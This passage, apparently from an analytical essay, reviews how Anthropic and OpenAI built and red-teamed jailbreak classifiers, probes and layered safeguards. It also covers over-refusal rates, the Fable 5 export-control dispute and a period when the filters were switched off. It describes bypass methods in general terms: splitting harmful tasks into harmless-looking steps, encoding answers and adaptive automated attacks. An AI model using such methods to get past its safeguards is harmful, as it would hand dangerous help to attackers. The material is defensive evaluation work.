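where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum reflects how the classifier works in use, since one high estimate is enough to stop an answer. But it provides a training signal only at the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so Anthropic introduces it gradually.

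An output classifier could recognise a harmful answer but stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases the text the user would already have seen was harmful.

### Red-teaming the prototype

Anthropic tested the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

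Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report passed more than five. One report seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer.

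The highest-scoring reports mostly took advantage of the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to match many points on the checklist. These answers were often much less useful than their scores suggest, so the number of passes probably overstates how much dangerous help participants obtained.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test therefore showed that very strict classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but not that a usable system could.

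In a separate public challenge, however, four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions.

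### Attack success, refusals and computing cost

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. They based it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the prototype used, enlarged the list of allowed topics and adjusted the thresholds to limit false positives. They tested it on jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the training data.

The attack success rate was 86% for Claude with its ordinary safety training, and Anthropic puts it at 4.4% with the classifiers. The first figure is high partly because Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed to get harmful answers even from a model with no safety training. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, many reworded to look harmless, attacks succeeded against Claude without classifiers only about 14% of the time. An input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding an output classifier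 lowered it to 0.5%. Both tests used fixed prompts, so neither measures how well the practical version would hold up against people trying to defeat it.

The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is only about 19 conversations, so the estimate is imprecise. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude.

The effect on chemistry is much larger than the average. Claude itself refused 3.6% of a set of users' ordinary chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough to distinguish advanced chemistry from weapons work.

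### Attacks that also weaken the model

Further testing showed that the classifiers were vulnerable to two kinds of attack. The first splits harmful material into pieces that look harmless separately. The second gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

Such attacks make the model's task harder and often make its answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this by applying two attacks to GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA. They tested Claude Opus 4 and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

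This loss gives some protection, especially against people who cannot tell whether an answer is right. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could weaken the model less, and OpenAI has found one that hardly weakens it at all. OpenAI's automated search produced a universal jailbreak, which the company tested on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened its defences. Because the model lost so little capability, the classifiers had to provide all of this protection.

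### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Both kinds of attack rely on each classifier checking only half of the conversation. Suppose a pupil and a homework tutor agree that names of fruit will stand for numbers. If the tutor answers "apple, pear", a filter that checks only the answer won't flag it, but one that also checks the pupil's instructions can detect that the tutor has given away the solution.

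Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then rereads the conversation as the answer grows, checking new tokens in batches. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier uses about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, mainly because it checks answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one.

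To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues ran new bug-bounty programmes with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier.

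Four of the 13 attacks got the model to answer all eight questions. Participants estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two attacks against the exchange classifier also got all eight answered, after 100 hours.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a lighter classifier checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a better classifier, which determines whether to block them. The threshold for escalation can be low because a false positive at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal. It also needs to be low, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

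Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the first threshold so that the cheap model flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, and it escalated about 10% of ordinary traffic. If the second model costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

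1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. With other improvements, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from the newer Haiku model and more efficient software, which alone cut the cost threefold.

Since the first stage was now responsible for most of the cost, the next step was to replace it with something cheaper still.

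### The linear probe

While Claude processes a conversation, it computes activations at every layer for every token and normally discards them. Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe uses them to estimate how likely it is that the exchange is harmful:

p_t = σ(z_t), with z_t = W · ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from all of Claude's layers. The probe multiplies each activation by its learned weight in W, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The total, z_t, is called the logit. The function σ converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −3 becomes 5%.

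A probe takes very little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

**Smoothing.** A single token can produce a misleadingly high logit. In training, the probe therefore uses the average over the last M tokens:

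z̄_t = (1/M) · (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)).

Cunningham and colleagues chose M = 16. If one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it each have a logit of −3, the average is about −2.2, or a probability of 10%. Without smoothing, that token alone would give a probability of over 99.9%. In use, the probe keeps an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

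**The weighted loss.** Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must judge at every token whether the exchange is harmful. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%, because the same text appears once with each label.

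Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe predicts harm most strongly. With y = 1 for a harmful exchange and y = 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is small when the predicted probability is close to the label. The sums run over all tokens with a full window of M. The parameter τ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits, and a very large τ would weight all tokens equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

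If the smoothed logit is −4 at a token in the harmless opening and 3 at a token in the harmful part, the later token gets about 1,100 (e^7) times as much weight. The probe can therefore classify the opening as harmless with almost no increase in its training loss. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises even a brief confident prediction of harm, which is appropriate because one flag can stop an answer.

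Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose attempts had not been used in training. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The probe missed fewer attacks than the cascade's lightweight first-stage model and slightly more than the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

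Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and combining them worked best. Using every layer also worked better than using a few, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, and none of these recorded attacks had been designed to evade it.

### Why the probe and the classifier miss different attacks

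In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the system blocks anything with a combined score above 0, and a disguised request gets a classifier logit of −1 but a probe logit of 3. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so the system still blocks it.

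Combining classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second classifier catches no additional ones.

Cunningham and colleagues ranked the jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The probe and the Haiku classifier differed more in their rankings than the two language-model classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two language models, even though the probe takes almost no extra compute.

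The most likely reason is that they use different evidence. The language-model classifiers had similar training and both judge only the text, so a disguise that fools one will often fool the other. The probe uses activations from the model that is answering. That model has to work out what a disguised request means to answer it usefully, and its activations may reflect this meaning even if the text looks harmless.

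The measurements support this explanation but don't prove it, since similar rankings are only indirect evidence of shared errors. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the test attacks, which inflates the combinations' measured performance, but equal weights worked almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible when the attacker is an outsider, who cannot see Claude's activations or calculate gradients through them. But someone with the weights could attack the activations directly, as researchers do in latent adversarial training.

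### A million exchanges

For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment, alongside the live service, to see what it would do with real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

At those rates, a million exchanges would go through the system as follows:

1. The probe checks all 1,000,000 and clears about 945,000 without further checks.
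2. It escalates about 55,000 to the Haiku classifier.
3. The combined score clears about 54,500 of these.
4. The system refuses about 500.

Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges end in a refusal. If the probe refused everything it flagged, it would block 110 times as many exchanges. The 500 refusals may include some real attacks, so there could be fewer than 500 false positives. The number of attacks among the 945,000 is unknown because nobody has correctly labelled every conversation in ordinary traffic.

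### Comparing the four systems

The table compares the four designs. Compute is relative to the separate input and output classifiers. The confidence intervals are calculated from the number of discoveries, assuming these occur independently and at a constant rate.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Discoveries | 95% confidence interval | Production traffic refused |
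|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is well supported. The final system uses about an eighth as much as the earlier cascade and less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

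The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, which compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt a version of the old design for this comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that. It also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade.

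The evidence on robustness is the weakest. All four confidence intervals overlap, and the final system's rate is based on a single discovery. If that system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 discoveries on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are more robust as a group, but there is hardly any evidence about which of them is the most robust.

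The guarded model also changed between tests. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier results suggest that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

For the two cascades, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks. Participants received practice questions and the checklists used to grade them, which would make attacks easier to find. Queries no longer used up participants' credits, which may have encouraged more attempts per discovery and so lowered the measured rate.

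The time needed to find an attack also doesn't show clearly whether the final system is harder to break. The one discovery against it took 30 hours, compared with an average of 33 hours for the earlier cascade. The fastest discovery against every other system took less than 30 hours, but the fastest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than a single one even if the systems are equally hard to break.

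No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. For the earlier, two-model cascade, Cunningham and colleagues claim only that no single attack from the programme produced answers to all eight in detail similar to the unguarded model's. They also report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that a better-equipped team would find. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert success against the final system, which was red-teamed for about 1,736 hours. Still, its lack of known universal jailbreaks is not strong evidence that none exist.

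### OpenAI's two-stage biology safeguard

OpenAI also uses a two-stage system to limit biological misuse of GPT-5.6. A fast classifier first checks whether a message is about a sensitive subject such as biology. If so, it passes the message to a slower reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which compares the content with a list of threats and can block the response.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, whereas OpenAI's looks for a topic. Recognising a topic is easier than judging whether a request is dangerous, and a disguised biology question may still be recognisable as biology. But a topic filter sends many harmless questions from students and researchers to the second stage, which takes more compute. An attack that hides the topic could also avoid the second stage.

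For Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. Some help identify the topic. Others look for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content and, if they find any, pause the answer while a separate check determines whether it should continue. Each model needs its own activation classifiers because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

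On a set of difficult biology examples, OpenAI's system caught 87.7% of harmful prompts, 89.7% of harmful responses and 94.8% overall. The overall figure is presumably higher because a conversation counts as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks made independent errors, both would miss about 1.3% of conversations (0.123 × 0.103) instead of 5.2%, so they probably tend to miss the same ones. These examples are much harder than ordinary traffic, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, so the results are not comparable with Anthropic's.

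The same two-stage design is also used for cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the second-stage model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which ordinary attackers cannot see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks before release, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

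OpenAI kept the design for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model together with its safeguards on requests it had labelled as ones to refuse or ones to answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. The filter may not have caused either change, because Astra's own refusals had also become stricter. In OpenAI's tests without the filter, the share of safe responses to the most severe biology requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%.

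## Claude Fable 5: refusal training and safety classifiers combined

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with both training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and classifiers that can stop it from answering. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend important software. One of Anthropic's tests gives an idea of the abilities the safeguards had to restrict. Models had to write working code that exploited known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's most capable public model.

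### Four layers

The first layer is the model's own training. Anthropic tested this layer with harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them without classifiers, and Fable 5 to 96.94% with its classifiers running, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5's new classifiers cover only a few subjects, so protection against most other kinds of harm comes almost entirely from the model's training.

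The second layer consists of those classifiers, which screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and building frontier language models. They also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. The cybersecurity system uses a probe followed by a language-model classifier, the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++.

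Anthropic trained this system on attacks too. It started with examples of harmful cybersecurity conversations and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave long agentic tasks extra weight in the training data because they make large-scale abuse possible.

The third layer is fallback. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can turn fallback on. With fallback, an ordinary user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, and an attacker whose request is caught gets only what a weaker model with its own safeguards will give.

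On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cybersecurity than Opus 4.8 does. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had already done some of the work by then. Also, nobody in the test was trying to evade the classifiers.

The last layer is analysis after the event. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. This cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it can reveal a jailbreak before many people use it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and every case involved a Haiku, Sonnet or Opus model. The absence of Fable 5 cases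 is only slightly reassuring, because the model was available for about two months of that period and the report presents only some of the cases Anthropic found.

### The safety margin

Most cybersecurity skills are dual-use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories and treats them differently on Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
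|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

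Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the blocked requests in the last two rows the safety margin. Anthropic expects these requests to be harmless but blocks them so that a small classifier failure lets through only requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and the least obvious harmful request scores 80. If the classifier blocks requests that score above 75, a disguise that lowers the score by 10 points gets that request through. If the threshold is 40 instead, the disguised request still scores 70 and is blocked. The disguise would still work on a request that normally scores 45, but that request was probably harmless anyway. The drawback is that the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 75.

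On this basis, Anthropic distinguishes between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour.

The margin works best against disguises that lower the score a little. If an attacker can make an exploit-writing task look like routine debugging, the score falls below the whole margin. Splitting a task into small steps may do this, since each step can be harmless by itself.

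### How the layers' errors combine

Anthropic describes its layers as individually imperfect but very hard to defeat together. How much protection a second layer adds depends on which attacks it misses. For any two layers,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they miss exactly the same attacks. For cases in between, with ρ as the correlation between the two layers' errors, the share is

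0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the figure for independent errors.

A model's refusals and a classifier's verdicts are likely to be somewhat correlated, because a story or false professional setting that hides a request's purpose from one may also hide it from the other. An adaptive attacker can also keep the attacks that beat the first layer and revise them until they beat the second. The average success rate across all attacks is then a poor measure of protection, because the attacker needs only one attack that defeats both layers.

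Layers whose errors are independent stop more attacks, but they also block more harmless requests, which annoys ordinary users. Two layers that each block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 2% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they block the same requests. Fallback eases this problem by making each false positive less disruptive.

An attacker who needs many harmful answers has to escape later analysis repeatedly. If that analysis had an independent 3% chance of catching each harmful answer, someone who needed one answer would escape 97% of the time, but someone who needed 100 would escape only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

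### Tests before the release

In Anthropic's main internal test, an automated attacker built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training tried to get Fable 5 to complete short offensive tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns per run and could go back a step or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Older Claude models could usually do the tasks, so when Fable 5 failed, the likely reason was its safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

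A bug bounty run with the security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. It produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work, though two attacks succeeded on single tasks. The private contest against Fable 5 itself had received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants also could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, although Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind.

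The UK AI Security Institute, a better-equipped tester, got further. Within a few hours, it developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its attack sometimes got an agent to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get the agent to complete a long one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it cautioned that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

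Another tester, Trajectory Labs, exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final version. It also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but those attacks did not work on other tasks.

By contrast, an unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks. The institute got a different result because it used adaptive attacks, which usually succeed more often than static ones like these. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts.

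*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the UK institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He doubts that the institute is close to the limit of what a capable attacker could find. If he is right, a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak reflects the participants' time and tools more than the strength of the safeguards.

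### Amazon's report and the export controls

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The 12 June order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained cybersecurity classifier.

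According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often, which makes it hard to judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

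Anthropic considered the bypass minor. When it repeated the tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed only the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

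Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, disputed that there had been a jailbreak at all. In her account, quoted in Willison's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026), Amazon's researchers tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She regarded their requests to the model as ordinary defensive work. In a June 2026 article, The Register quoted her argument that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. On this view, the export controls did more harm than the bypass because they took a good tool away from defenders.

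Government officials evidently saw more danger in the report, at least at first, and there is a reasonable case for their caution. Anthropic's comparison shows that an attacker would have gained nothing from these particular answers, but it does not by itself show that the technique would have failed on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Fable 5's safeguards exist to stop attackers from getting help with such flaws, and known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether they would. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, and that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

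If Anthropic's account is right, the retrained classifier added little security in this case, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic later relaxed the rule. The system card for Fable 5.1 states that the newer model will let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, although Anthropic widened its safety margin in other respects. Fable 5.1 therefore permits much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, but not writing exploits.

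### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

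Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn of it?

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

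Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same finding gets a lower rating today because every security scanner detects the flaw, so the model gives an attacker no added capability.

By the same reasoning, the June bypass would probably have rated CJS-0 or close to it, since weaker models could produce the same results. That rating is sensible for the answers the researchers obtained, but a rating based on demonstrated output can miss a technique's potential if the testers tried it only on easy targets. The right to raise a rating helps only if someone tests the technique on harder targets. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it had just lost access to its own market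 over a finding it considered minor.

Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme on HackerOne for people who find jailbreaks in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

### The cost to users

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is much more than the 0.05% of traffic that the weapons classifiers flagged in their trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and is counted if any one of them is flagged. Still, much of the difference is probably because Fable 5's classifiers cover a wider range of subjects.

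Anthropic's standard test of over-refusal does not show this drawback. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects without a system prompt, and 0.49% with the Claude.ai system prompt. If a classifier flags a request and Opus 4.8 then answers it, the user still gets an answer, so a test that counts refusals would presumably not include it.

Whether 5% is too much depends on the alternative. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that without such broad filters, Anthropic would not have released Fable 5, and everyone would have used Opus for 100% of their sessions. That comparison is fair for most users but less helpful to biologists, for whom Fable 5 was at first little different from Opus 4.8.

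Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, because models of this class had become useful for real research. Without being trained for the task, they did better than specialised models in one test at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell. That skill can help researchers design gene therapies, and a similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The purpose of a request is also not always clear from its content, since researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

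On 7 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mostly benefits students, clinicians, and people who want to understand a symptom or a laboratory result.

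Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but published no detection rate alongside the 85% figure. The drop in false positives could come from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one. The rewritten constitution suggests that much of it came from greater accuracy, but outsiders can't confirm this without both error rates.

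### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

Classifiers protect only the traffic they check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases without adequate screening. Anthropic closed the gap before releasing Fable 5, so the exchanges involved earlier models.

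The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which switched off both blocking and the recording of flagged traffic for later review. Two layers therefore failed together, which is the worst case when calculating their combined protection. Measuring how often each layer misses an attack would not reveal such a failure, because those tests assume that both layers are running.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The evidence for this is fairly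 good, but it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, since staff read only flagged conversations. Anthropic also acknowledged that finding this gap makes it more likely that similar ones exist.

The report describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the Mythos class, without its biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz comments that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had reached the model without passing through them, rather than found a jailbreak.

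Another check is self-assessment, in which a model judges whether its own conversations involve misuse. It identified 78% of flagged conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These detection rates are too low to rely on alone. They also cover only conversations that another process had already flagged, so they do not measure how much otherwise undetected misuse self-assessment would find.
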